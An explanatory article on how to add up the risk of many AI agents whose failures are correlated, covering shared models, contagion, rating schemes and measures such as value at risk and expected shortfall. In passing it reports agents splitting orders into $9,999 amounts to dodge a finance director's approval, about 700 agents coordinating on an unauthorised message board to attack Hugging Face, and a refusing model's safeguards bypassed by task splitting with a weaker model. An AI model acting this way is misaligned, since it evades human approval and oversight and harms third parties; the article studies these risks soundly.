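# Adding Up the Risk of Many AI Agents When Their Failures Are Correlated

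## From the risk of one agent to the risk of many

Aggregating AI agent risk means using assessments of individual agents to estimate how much harm many agents could do together. A bank faces this problem when it has scored its agents one by one and its board asks how exposed the bank is overall. An insurer that covers agents at many companies faces it too, as does a regulator watching a whole market. The problem is hard because agents tend to run on the same few models and services, so a single event can make many of them fail at once.

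An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools, with limited human review of each step. Most recent agents are built around a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as working in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out (a payment, a database query, a change to a file), the result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats. The human user sets the goal and the agent decides how to reach it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives this division of labour as the reason an agent's actions can surprise the people responsible for it.

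A fleet is the set of deployed agents whose combined risk someone wants to judge, whoever owns them. It may be one hospital's triage assistants or every trading agent in a market. Its agents need not communicate. Reid and colleagues, who consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, found that organisations often run several agents but rarely connect them on purpose. Coding tools were an exception, because they start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. A large fleet can still have little variety, because an organisation can start hundreds of copies from one specification, and any flaw in the specification is then in every copy.

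A rating is a score, tier or estimate of the risk of one agent assessed on its own. For example, *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores an agent that executes trades at 35.2 and one that feeds a status dashboard at 1.6.

Systemic risk is the risk of harm to a whole system or a large part of it, as opposed to harm from one agent. The term comes from finance, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces it from studies of the 1930s bank runs to the European rules written after the 2008 crisis. One of the most cited definitions, by Kaufman and Scott, contrasts the breakdown of an entire system with the breakdown of its parts. Schwarcz later emphasised how one event sets off losses that pass along a chain of institutions. Hacker and colleagues add that systemic harm can exceed the total of the individual harms, as when an institution stops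 functioning, and may be irreversible. They also criticise the European Union's AI Act for tying systemic risk mainly to the capabilities of single advanced models, whereas research on finance has looked at how the parts interact.

Systematic and systemic risk are easily confused. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) calls risk systematic when many parties share it, so that adding more parties does not average it away, and systemic when it threatens the system as a whole. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a shared model makes systematic risk systemic.

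### Averages, joint failures and bad months

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 agents, each agent has a 1% chance per month of a serious failure, and each failure causes a loss of one unit. These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not measurements. Adding the agents' expected losses gives 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 units a month.

The 1% is a marginal probability, meaning the chance that a given agent fails, whatever the others do. The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of agents failing or not failing. For 1,000 agents there are 2<sup>1000</sup> combinations, a number with 302 digits, and the marginal probabilities alone don't determine how likely most of them are.

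Two fleets of 1,000 agents illustrate the extremes. In both, each agent has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, so an average of ten fail each month. In the independent fleet, one agent's failure has no bearing on another's. More than 18 agents fail in fewer than one month in 100, and a month without any failure occurs about once in 1,900 years. In the lockstep fleet, either every agent fails or none does. On average, 99 months in 100 pass without a failure, and all 1,000 agents fail in the remaining month. Because each agent's chance of failing is the same in both fleets, an assessor who examined only one agent, however carefully, could not tell which fleet it belonged to.

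Real fleets lie somewhere between, and the usual measure of where is the failure correlation: how strongly one agent's failure goes with another's, from 0 (no linear association) to 1 (always together). For two agents with the same marginal probability *p* and failure correlation *ρ*, the chance that both fail in the same month is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 1% and no correlation, the chance that both agents fail in the same month is 0.01%, or one month in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to 0.109%, about eleven times as much. If one of the two agents fails, the chance that the other fails in the same month is then 10.9% instead of 1%. But correlation only describes pairs of agents. Two fleets can have the same correlation between every pair and still differ in the chance that 500 agents fail at once, so calculating that chance requires the joint distribution.

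Several numbers can summarise what a fleet might lose. The expected loss is the average over all months, which is ten units for both the independent and the lockstep fleet. Value at risk is the loss exceeded only with a stated small probability. At 1%, it is 18 units for the independent fleet. Because value at risk does not measure how large losses get beyond that threshold, analysts often add the expected shortfall, which is the average loss over the worst cases, here the worst 1% of months. It is about 19 units for the independent fleet and 1,000 for the lockstep fleet.

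### How failures come to coincide

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the broadest account of what can go wrong among many agents. It distinguishes three failure modes. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as between sellers who should compete.

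Hammond and colleagues then list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- information asymmetries, where some agents hold information that others lack;
- network effects, where small changes in the agents or their connections change the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, in training or in the market, that favour undesirable behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other;
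- problems of commitment and trust, including the use of binding commitments to make threats;
- emergent agency, where a group has capabilities or goals that none of its members has;
- multi-agent security, meaning attacks that become possible only when many agents interact.

The list is not meant to be complete, and its entries overlap. It includes correlated failure under network effects. If a few similar models power most agents, those agents share weaknesses and biases.

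Anyone adding up risk ratings needs to sort failures differently, by why they occur together. The simplest reason is a fault in a shared dependency, a component such as a base model, cloud region, tool or protocol that several agents rely on. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, gives an invented but realistic example. A bank's fraud-detection system has five specialised agents, all variants of one base model, and fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model consistently misclassifies. All five agents miss the fraud, and because they agree, the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate. Buying models from several suppliers may reduce this risk less than it seems to, since different models often share training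 data, design and training methods.

Agents can also fail together because they all receive the same input from the outside world at the same moment. Trading programs are a familiar example. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes, with trading volume almost eight times that of the same period the day before. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues point out that instability in such events can come from synchronisation, in which programs with similar strategies read the same or closely related signals and all try to sell at once. This can happen even if the programs have no common supplier. The crash is an imperfect example because the programs' own sales also moved the prices that other programs were reading.

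A faulty base model and a market-wide signal are both common causes, meaning that one event makes several agents fail without any of them affecting another. Contagion is the spread of a failure from one agent to others through messages, outputs or actions. In another of the Gradient Institute's invented cases, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. The purchasing agent places rush orders for the materials, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books trucks and warehouses in three states. These three agents all act correctly on what they receive.

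An experiment supports the idea that errors build up along such chains. Hammond and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how many of ten factual questions per article the model could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so this figure is weak evidence about current models. Contagion can also occur between agents that nobody has connected. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents with separate assignments exchanged information on an unauthorised message board, and how about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

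Finally, interaction effects can cause harm without any single agent malfunctioning. Reid and colleagues describe a retailer with two agents. One manages stock, with a target of having products available whenever customers order. The other manages cash, with a target of keeping little money tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders three months of reserves, the cash agent delays the orders, and the stock agent marks everything as critical. The cash agent then requires the finance director's approval for any order above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its purchases into orders of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and swings between shortage and surplus, while both agents meet their own targets. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) make the general point in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that well-behaved components do not always produce a well-behaved system, so an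 assessor has to judge effects at the level of the whole system.

In a 2024 experiment summarised by Hammond and colleagues, Jones and colleagues tried to produce vulnerable code with two language models, a capable one that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that does not. Either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the experimenters split the task so that the capable model did the difficult but innocent-looking parts, the pair succeeded 43% of the time.

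In practice the routes combine. The fraud case needs both a shared blind spot and a new trick from outside. According to the 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, a shared model also makes contagion worse, because an agent is less likely to catch a mistake in a message if it has the same blind spot as the sender. Interaction can also act like a common cause. Nagaraj and Lee prove, within a simplified model of a fleet, that agents that defer to one another more under stress face a shared risk even if each runs on a different AI model and suffers independent shocks.

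The discussion so far treats failures as accidents, but an attacker can look for a weakness that many agents share and choose when to exploit it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which inputs crafted to defeat one model also defeated others, to the extent that the models shared structure. Nagaraj and Lee reason that if the attacker's gain grows in proportion to the number of agents and the cost of the attack does not, each added agent makes the common model a better target. In the running example, the 1% might accurately reflect accidents over many months and still underestimate the risk in the month when someone finds a flaw common to all 1,000 agents.

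### The argument against adding

From these materials comes an argument that a total of single-agent ratings gives false comfort. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Assessors rate each agent in isolation.
2. To judge the fleet, they add the ratings.
3. The agents' failures share causes.
4. Systemic harm depends on how many agents fail together.

Therefore the sum of the ratings understates systemic risk.

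In the running example, the sum is ten units a month, but the worry is a month in which hundreds of agents fail. Ten separate failures may mean ten refunds and some repair work. Several hundred at once could leave a payment system without working agents or enough staff to take over.

Hammond and colleagues explain the first step of the argument most clearly. They write that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation, although those systems will soon interact. A system that works as intended when tested alone, they argue, may still contribute to serious harm across a network.

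Reid and colleagues write in the Gradient Institute's 2025 report that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." That report deals with agents that all belong to one organisation, and they expect trouble even there, despite common oversight and aligned objectives. The 2026 report extends the analysis to agents of different organisations and to the open internet, and states that failures "do not decompose across individual agents". This goes further than the numbered argument, whose four steps concern failures that each agent's rating does count but that occur together. The retailer's two conflicting agents produce a loss that would appear in neither agent's rating, since each agent did what its owner had asked.

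The third source is financial regulation, which has long separated the safety of one firm (microprudential) from the safety of the system (macroprudential). A bank can look sound by itself but hold the same assets as every other bank, so they all get into trouble when those assets fall in value. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, apply this distinction to agents. They argue that financial stability rests on the premise that distress is mostly particular to one institution, so the rest of the system can absorb it. That premise fails when many decision-makers depend on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers use to build many applications. Checking each firm's use of the model then addresses risk at the wrong level, so they want supervisors to limit shared dependence before anything goes wrong. Their argument is mathematical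 and uses illustrative parameters, and they describe estimating those parameters from real deployments as an unsolved problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reaches a related result for language-model agents in financial markets, where correlated errors do not average out as the number of agents grows.

Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the possibility that one event causes losses on many policies. It can bankrupt an insurer that has priced each policy correctly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) judges that accumulation risk from AI is currently low, or manageable by excluding certain losses from cover, because most deployments are narrow and the market is young. The paper expects this to change quickly as companies come to depend on a few model providers.

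## What a single-agent rating measures, and whether it can be added

The argument against adding starts from the claims that assessors rate each agent in isolation and that they judge a fleet by adding the ratings. Published rating schemes largely support the first claim but give less support to the second, since none of the four schemes described here adds ratings across agents. People who have the ratings can still add them, though, so it matters what the ratings measure.

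### Four rating schemes

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) provides a form that a company can fill in for each agent it builds. The assessor scores the agent 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. These include how closely people supervise the agent, which actions it may take, how many systems it can reach, how widely an error would spread, how sensitive its data are and whether anyone can undo what it does. The assessor also places the agent on a five-level autonomy scale, from L1, where the user directs every action, to L5, where the user can only watch.

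An agent's tier depends on the highest of its twelve scores, except that autonomy level L5 always puts it in the high tier. A single 3 also puts it in the high tier, a highest score of 2 puts it in the medium tier, and the low tier requires a 1 on every dimension. The rules also give an average score of 1.5 as the threshold between low and medium, but the average never changes the tier. An agent can only average 1.5 if it has at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out the low tier. One worked example, a decision-support agent, totals only 17 points out of 36 but is in the high tier because it handles regulated data. An agent with a 2 on every dimension would total 24 and be in the medium tier.

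Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently. Their examples show how much this can matter. They give a typical transaction agent, which handles purchases and payments, a 1 for the actions it may take, and rate it medium-risk overall. Yet full authority to execute transactions scores a 3 on their rubric, and one 3 would make the agent high-risk.

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score single actions, such as submitting a form, instead of whole agents. A language model, with human help where it is uncertain, gives the action a score *s* between 0 and 1 on each of several dimensions, such as consent, privacy and reversibility. If a dimension matters in several contexts, *s* is a weighted average over them. Each dimension also has a weight *u* for its importance. The overall score, called gamma, is

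γ = 100 × (*u*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> + …) / (*u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub> + …).

This score is a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 100. Under the sample thresholds, an action below 30 goes ahead automatically, one between 30 and 60 needs safeguards, and anything higher goes to a person. In one example, creating an account for a user on an untrusted website scores 58, so the agent must first confirm the email address and verify the user.

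An average can hide one serious problem. With ten equally weighted dimensions, an action that scores 1.0 on one and 0.1 on the other nine has a gamma of 19 and would go ahead automatically. Satta Chiris and Mishra therefore report the variance of the scores alongside gamma and recommend a targeted review when gamma is low but the variance is high.

The trading agent's 35.2 and the dashboard agent's 1.6 come from the Degree of Autonomy score in *Recursive Governance*. It has three ingredients: impact *I* from 1 to 10, autonomy *A* from 1 to 5, and a tool score *T*. Each tool adds between 0.5 (reading internal data) and 5 (irreversible actions such as wire transfers) to *T*, up to a limit of 20. The formula is

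*R* = 0.6 × *I* × *A* + 0.4 × *T*,

with a maximum of 38. Agents at 28.5 or above are in Tier 1, the highest, those from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3. For the trading agent, *I* is 10, *A* is 5 and *T* is 13, which gives 30 + 5.2 = 35.2.

The limit on *T* keeps an agent from ranking high merely because it has many harmless tools. One agent in the paper's inventory has 60 read-only tools and very little impact or autonomy. Adding tool points to *I* × *A* would give it a score of 32, but the formula gives 9.2. The paper's claim that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier is too broad. The proof shows only that tools alone cannot lift an agent out of Tier 3. An agent with an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 4 scores 24 without any tools, which puts it in Tier 2. Adding 23 read-only tools for internal data would raise its score to 28.6 and move it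 into Tier 1.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace to assess general-purpose AI systems, not individual deployed agents. Assessors write scenarios of how the system could cause harm, then place each in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. The severity bands begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for financial and other harm. Most likelihood bands cover a factor of ten, such as from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

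In the three schemes designed for agents, the score does not reflect what an agent shares with other agents. ARC includes a question about whether an agent controls others, and a supplementary checklist mentions coordination between agents, but the checklist affects only the recommended controls. *Recursive Governance* has institutions register each agent's base model and provider, but *R* does not use this information. Wisakanto and colleagues come closer, because a general-purpose model is a dependency shared by every agent built on it, but they list failures that coincide across several AI systems as a problem for future research.

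The schemes also differ in how they combine results. In ARC, a multi-agent system gets the highest tier among its agents, on the grounds that a high-risk agent can pass its effects on to the others. Wisakanto and colleagues also use the highest value, but they take it across the scenarios for a single system, so that milder scenarios do not dilute the worst one. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest monitoring whole systems with aggregated gamma scores but give no rule for aggregating them. *Recursive Governance* keeps the agents' scores separate and adds penalties when an agent depends, directly or through other agents, on one that has failed.

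### Order and quantity

An ordinal scale only ranks things. ARC's medium tier is worse than low and better than high, but ARC does not define by how much. The direction of the numbering is also a convention, since Tier 1 is the lowest risk in ARC and the highest in *Recursive Governance*. A cardinal scale measures quantities in a unit, such as dollars or deaths, so differences and totals are meaningful.

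The sum of ordinal ratings depends on the numbers chosen to label the tiers. Suppose one fleet has four medium-tier agents and another has two high-tier agents. If the low, medium and high tiers are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the totals are 8 and 6, and the medium-tier fleet looks riskier. The labels 1, 10 and 100 express the same order equally well, but they give totals of 40 and 200, so the high-tier fleet looks riskier.

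Averages have the same weakness. With the first set of labels, a fleet of one high-tier and two low-tier agents averages 1.67, which is lower than an all-medium fleet's 2. With the second set, it averages 34, which is higher than the all-medium fleet's 10. The maximum and the count of agents in each tier don't have this weakness, because relabelling never changes which tier is highest or how many agents are in each.

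A score with decimals isn't necessarily cardinal. If *R* measured a quantity of risk, 22 agents that feed status dashboards would be as risky as one agent that executes trades, since 22 × 1.6 = 35.2. The definitions of impact and autonomy don't support that equivalence. The multiplication inside *R* has a similar problem. An agent with an impact of 10 that needs human approval for every action has the same product as a fully autonomous agent with an impact of 2. For the two to be equivalent, an impact of 10 would have to mean five times the harm of an impact of 2, and requiring approval for every action would have to cut the risk to a fifth of its level under full autonomy. The definitions only give examples, such as read-only retrieval for an impact of 1 and direct write access to a trading system for 10.

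Risk analysts have debated this for years for risk matrices, which are grids that give a rating to each combination of likelihood and severity. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) summarises a critique begun by the risk analyst Anthony Cox, who proved that a matrix can rank risks worse than chance.

A simple matrix shows how that can happen. Suppose it counts likelihoods above 50% and losses above $50,000 as high, and rates a hazard low if neither is high and medium if one is. A 45% chance of losing $45,000 is rated low, with an expected loss of $20,250, while a 10% chance of losing $80,000 is rated medium, with an expected loss of only $8,000. If likely hazards tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe, the matrix can rank many pairs of hazards in the wrong order.

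The risk table of Wisakanto and colleagues contains a reversal of this kind. At the lower limits of its bands, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 500 million deaths (500,000 expected deaths) is level 8, while a 1 in 10 chance of 3.5 million deaths (350,000 expected deaths) is level 9. The mildest cell in level 8 begins at 4,000 expected deaths, so the expected deaths of two scenarios at that level can differ by a factor of more than 100.

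*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* argues for replacing such ratings with fully quantitative estimates, expressed as ranges of values. Wisakanto and colleagues defend coarse bands because a precise probability for an unprecedented event would be false precision. These positions are close, because the bands are also ranges of values, measured in deaths and probability. Converting the bands to levels from 0 to 9 discards those units, so an assessor who needs a total can work from the bands instead.

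### Sum, average and maximum

The table below applies the three simplest rules to three fleets, with ARC's tiers numbered 1 to 3.

| Fleet | Sum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high-tier agent | 3 | 3 | 3 (high) |
| 1,000 medium-tier agents on one base model | 2,000 | 2 | 2 (medium) |
| 1,000 medium-tier agents spread over ten base models | 2,000 | 2 | 2 (medium) |

The sum is the only one of the three that grows with the size of the fleet, but how fast it grows depends on the tier labels. If the labels were 1, 2 and 5,000, the single high-tier agent would have a higher sum than either of the larger fleets.

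The average is the least suitable. If the owner of the high-tier agent deploys 999 low-tier agents beside it, the average drops from 3 to 1.002, although the dangerous agent is still running and 999 more agents could now fail.

The maximum rating never falls when a fleet grows, but it is the same for 1,000 medium-tier agents as for one. Using the maximum loses little for a handful of scenarios about a single system, because on a scale with steps of a factor of ten, the largest expected harm often outweighs all the others together. This is no longer true when many of the expected harms are equal, as they are for copies of one agent. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of causing an accident that kills about 1,000 people, which the table of Wisakanto and colleagues puts at level 4. If 1,000 such agents fail independently, the chance of at least one accident in a year is about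 18%, which the same table puts at level 7, while the maximum of the 1,000 ratings is still 4.

Using the maximum also means assuming that a combination of agents is no more dangerous than its most dangerous member. This was false in the experiment where two language models wrote vulnerable code far more often together than either did alone.

All three rules give the last two fleets in the table the same result, as would any other formula applied to the tiers, because both fleets have 1,000 agents with the same rating. Their risks may still differ greatly. In the extreme case, agents on the same model always fail together and different models fail independently. The fleet on one model is then the lockstep fleet of the running example. With the same 1% monthly chance of failure per agent, the fleet on ten models loses at least 100 agents in about one month out of ten, but practically never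 loses all 1,000. A payment system that can operate without 100 of its agents would be far safer with the fleet on ten models.

### What tiers are good for

Ranking agents is enough to decide which ones need stricter controls, and most of the schemes use tiers for this purpose. In ARC, a low-tier agent needs documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. A medium-tier agent also needs limits on its behaviour, closer monitoring and a kill switch. High-tier agents need outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and the board may have to approve their deployment. *Recursive Governance* requires an agent in its top tier to undergo simulated attacks and supply at least 500 samples of its reasoning, while an agent in the bottom tier needs only a check on the distribution of its outputs.

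The maximum is well justified for this purpose. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. Read-only access to 11 systems does not make it safer to let an agent send irrevocable payments through a twelfth. They also consider the objection that the rule is too strict and may discourage useful products. They say, for example, that ambient voice technology, which the UK's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features, has greatly improved clinical efficiency. They reply that identifying such features early gives developers time to build safeguards.

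However, a rule that is cautious about one agent can be lenient about many. In a company with 1,000 medium-tier copies of an agent, each copy gets a kill switch, but the ratings don't require the outside validation or board approval that a single high-tier agent might need. If the company assessed the whole fleet as one system, the fleet would be in the high tier, because an error that affects the entire enterprise scores a 3 for blast radius, ARC's term for the scale of potential harm. ARC's rule for multi-agent systems doesn't require that assessment, because it gives the system the highest tier among its members.

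### Expected harm, a rating that can be added

Nagaraj and Lee derive a cardinal rating from the formula banks use for the expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability of default, the share of the money lost in a default and the amount owed at that time. For an agent, the corresponding formula is

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach.

It applies to one bounded session of work. If each step has a probability *h* of going harmfully wrong, the probability of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>. With *h* at 0.4% and 12 steps, that is 4.7%. Letting the agent take 24 steps before anyone reviews its work raises the probability to 9.2%. (Nagaraj and Lee say that the risk grows faster than the number of steps, but by their own formula it grows slightly more slowly.)

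Severity is the damage multiplied by the share that nobody repairs. If people detect 80% of harmful actions in time and can repair 75% of those, they repair 60% of the damage, and severity counts the other 40%. Reach, which Nagaraj and Lee also call blast radius, is how much the action can affect, such as the number of accounts. It should include permissions the agent doesn't normally use, since an attacker may activate them. If the agent in this example can reach 100 accounts and would do $100 of damage to each, its expected harm is 0.047 × $40 × 100, or about $188 per session.

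Amounts like this can be added across agents, including agents of different kinds. If 1,000 such agents each run one session, their combined expected harm is about $188,000. This total is the same however correlated their failures are, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. The ratings must cover the same period and use the same unit, and no loss may appear in two agents' ratings. They must also account for how often each agent runs. A gamma score does not, because an action has the same gamma whether an agent performs it once a year or 10,000 times a day.

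Harms can be added only if they are measured in a common unit, which is a serious restriction. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between a leaked customer record, a lost dollar and a breach of compliance rules, and that choosing one anyway hides a value judgement inside a constant. A fleet therefore needs a separate total for each kind of harm. They add that an expected value cannot express an absolute prohibition, because a large enough benefit would outweigh any finite penalty and make the forbidden action acceptable. The formula also needs data that few organisations have. Harmful actions are rare and attackers keep changing their methods, so past frequencies may be a poor guide to *h*.

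Even with good data for each factor, multiplying the three averages can give the wrong answer. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer-service sessions of 12 steps each. An attack occurred in 3% of the sessions and worsened all three factors at once. The chance of a financially harmful action rose from 0.4% to 18% per step, the share of recoverable damage that people could repair fell from 85% to 25%, and the reach grew by a factor of 2.5. By the formula, the expected loss from recoverable damage is about 240 times as large in an attacked session as in an ordinary one.

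The product of the three averages was $838 per session, but the true average loss was $1,775, more than twice as much. The discrepancy comes from a basic fact about averages. For any two quantities *X* and *Y*,

average of *XY* = (average of *X*) × (average of *Y*) + covariance of *X* and *Y*,

where the covariance is positive if the two tend to be high at the same time. Multiplying the averages leaves out the covariance. The error was largest for the worst sessions: one session in 1,000 lost more than $373,084, and attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1%.

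Nagaraj and Lee chose all of these parameters for illustration, so the factor of two is not an estimate for real agents. Multiplying the averages understates the expected harm here because the factors get worse together. It could overstate the harm if the most damaging actions were also the easiest to detect and reverse.

When the factors worsen together, multiplying their averages makes each agent's rating too low, so the sum of the ratings is also too low, even if the agents fail independently. For 1,000 agents running one session each, this method gives a total of $838,000 instead of $1,775,000. An assessor can correct this by estimating expected harm separately for attacked and ordinary sessions, weighting each estimate by how often that kind of session occurs, and then adding across agents.

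## When adding understates the risk, and when it does not

Bank regulators have added up risk figures for decades, and people in banking usually suspect the total is too high. Under the international Basel II rules, a bank separately calculated the capital it needed against credit risk (borrowers who don't pay) and market risk (movements in prices, interest rates and exchange rates), then added the two amounts. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2008), in *Regulatory capital for market and credit risk interaction*, describe a widespread belief that this sum was conservative, so any change to the rule should reduce the requirement. The reasoning was that a bank's worst year for loans need not be its worst year for trading. The argument against adding agents' ratings is the opposite, that the sum is too low.

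Each view is right for only some quantities. To see which, suppose assessors have rated each agent correctly on its own, so any error in the total comes from how they combine the ratings.

### The average

A fleet's expected loss is the sum of its agents' expected losses, however correlated their failures are. Suppose a table has a row for each of the 1,000 agents in the running example, a column for each month, and a 1 wherever an agent failed. Adding by row or by column gives the same total. Correlation gathers the 1s into fewer columns but doesn't change how many are in each row, so the independent and lockstep fleets both average ten failures a month. An insurer can therefore add the agents' expected losses to find the premium that would cover its claims in the long run.

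There is one condition. Each rating has to describe the agent as it behaves inside the fleet, and a test of the agent in isolation may give a different number. Nagaraj and Lee model agents that respond to each other by letting each agent's loss include a fraction *λ* of the average loss of the others. If *m*<sub>0</sub> is an agent's average loss when it works alone and *m* is its average loss in the fleet, then *m* = *m*<sub>0</sub> + *λm*, which gives

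*m* = *m*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *λ*).

With *λ* at 0.5, the average loss doubles. Ratings from isolated tests would total 10 units a month for a fleet that loses 20. The addition is still correct, but the ratings come from testing agents in isolation, and nobody uses them that way. Nagaraj and Lee also point out that a constant *λ* doesn't create bad months by itself. In a large fleet without a common shock, it raises the average loss but leaves the loss almost as predictable as before.

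### The spread around the average

Correlation doesn't affect the average, but it has a large effect on how far a typical month is from that average. The usual measure of this spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, or its square root, the standard deviation. An agent that fails with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.0099 when *p* is 1%.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all the pairs. A fleet of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1) pairs, counting each pair once in each order, and each contributes *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *ρ* is the failure correlation. The total number of failures therefore has the variance

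*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

For 1,000 independent agents, the variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation is about 3.1 failures. At a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 999 and the standard deviation is about 31.6. This seemingly weak correlation has such a large effect because the 1,000 agents form 999,000 ordered pairs, which together contribute 989 of the 999 in variance.

Dividing the number of failures by *n* gives the share of the fleet that fails, whose variance is

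*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *ρ*)/*n* + *ρ*].

The term containing *n* shrinks as the fleet grows. The other term, *ρp*(1 − *p*), is the correlation times the variance of a single agent, and adding agents does not reduce it. With *ρ* at 0.1, the standard deviation of the failing share is 3.16 percentage points for 1,000 agents and 3.15 for a million.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* measures such a floor. The experimenters gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios and isolated the part of each model's orders not explained by the gap between price and true value. The variance of this part was 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over an unlimited number of similar models would only reduce it to 0.010, about half.

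These numbers describe trades, not failures, and correlated trades can be useful. In the same paper's simulated markets, prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every model read the same misleading commentary, the pricing error was five to seven times as large with only language models trading as with only random traders. Correlation strengthened the effect of the models' shared judgement, whether that judgement was right or wrong.

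Two ways of adding up the spread can err in opposite directions. In the running example, one agent has a standard deviation of 0.0995. Adding the standard deviations of 1,000 agents gives 99.5, which is correct for the lockstep fleet and too high for any other. Adding their variances and taking the square root gives 3.1, which is correct for the independent fleet and too low for any fleet with positive correlation.

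### Value at risk

Value at risk can mislead in either direction. If each of 100 agents has a 0.8% chance of failing in a month, and each failure costs one unit, then each agent's value at risk at the 1% level is zero, because its chance of failing is below 1%. The sum for the fleet is therefore also zero.

If the agents fail independently, three or fewer fail in 99.1% of months, but two or fewer in only 95.3%. The fleet's value at risk is therefore 3, and the sum, which is zero, is too low. If all 100 agents fail together, 99.2% of months pass without any failure, so the fleet's value at risk is zero and equals the sum. Value at risk is therefore higher for the fleet that loses three or four agents in a bad month than for the fleet that can lose all of them.

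A small increase in the failure rate makes adding overstate the risk instead of understating it. At 1.2% per agent, each agent fails often enough to have a value at risk of 1, so the sum jumps from 0 to 100. The independent fleet's true value at risk only rises from 3 to 4.

*Expected Shortfall* points out that value at risk gives only the smallest loss in the worst cases. In Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative simulation of customer-service sessions, the value at risk at the 1% level was about $17,000, while the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions was about $166,000.

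When losses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the value at risk of the total cannot exceed the sum of the individual values at risk. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* explains that this is because value at risk is then proportional to the standard deviation. The result does not cover rare failures that either happen or don't, because their losses are far from normally distributed.

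### Expected shortfall

Adding the agents' expected shortfalls never understates the fleet's, provided the fleet's loss is the sum of its agents' losses. For each of the same 100 agents, the worst 1% of months consists of the 0.8% in which it fails and another 0.2% in which it doesn't, so its expected shortfall is 0.8 / 1 = 0.8 units, and the sum for all 100 is 80. If all the agents fail together, the fleet loses 100 units in 0.8% of months, so its expected shortfall is also 80 and the sum is correct. If they fail independently, the fleet's expected shortfall is about 4, so the sum is about 20 times too high.

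The sum is a ceiling because, in the fleet's worst 1% of months, an agent's average loss can't be higher than in its own worst 1% of months, when it loses the most. Adding up these average losses over all agents gives the fleet's expected shortfall, so it can't be higher than the sum of the agents' expected shortfalls. The two are equal when every agent's worst months are also the fleet's worst months.

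This property is called subadditivity. It means that the risk of a whole is at most the sum of the risks of its parts. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) lists it as one of four properties that a sensible measure should have, and calls a measure with all four "coherent". The other three are easier to accept. A position that always does at least as well as another must not count as riskier, doubling a position must double its risk, and adding cash must reduce the risk by the amount added. Value at risk meets these three but fails subadditivity. In the independent fleet, the value at risk of the whole is 3, while the values at risk of the parts sum to 0.

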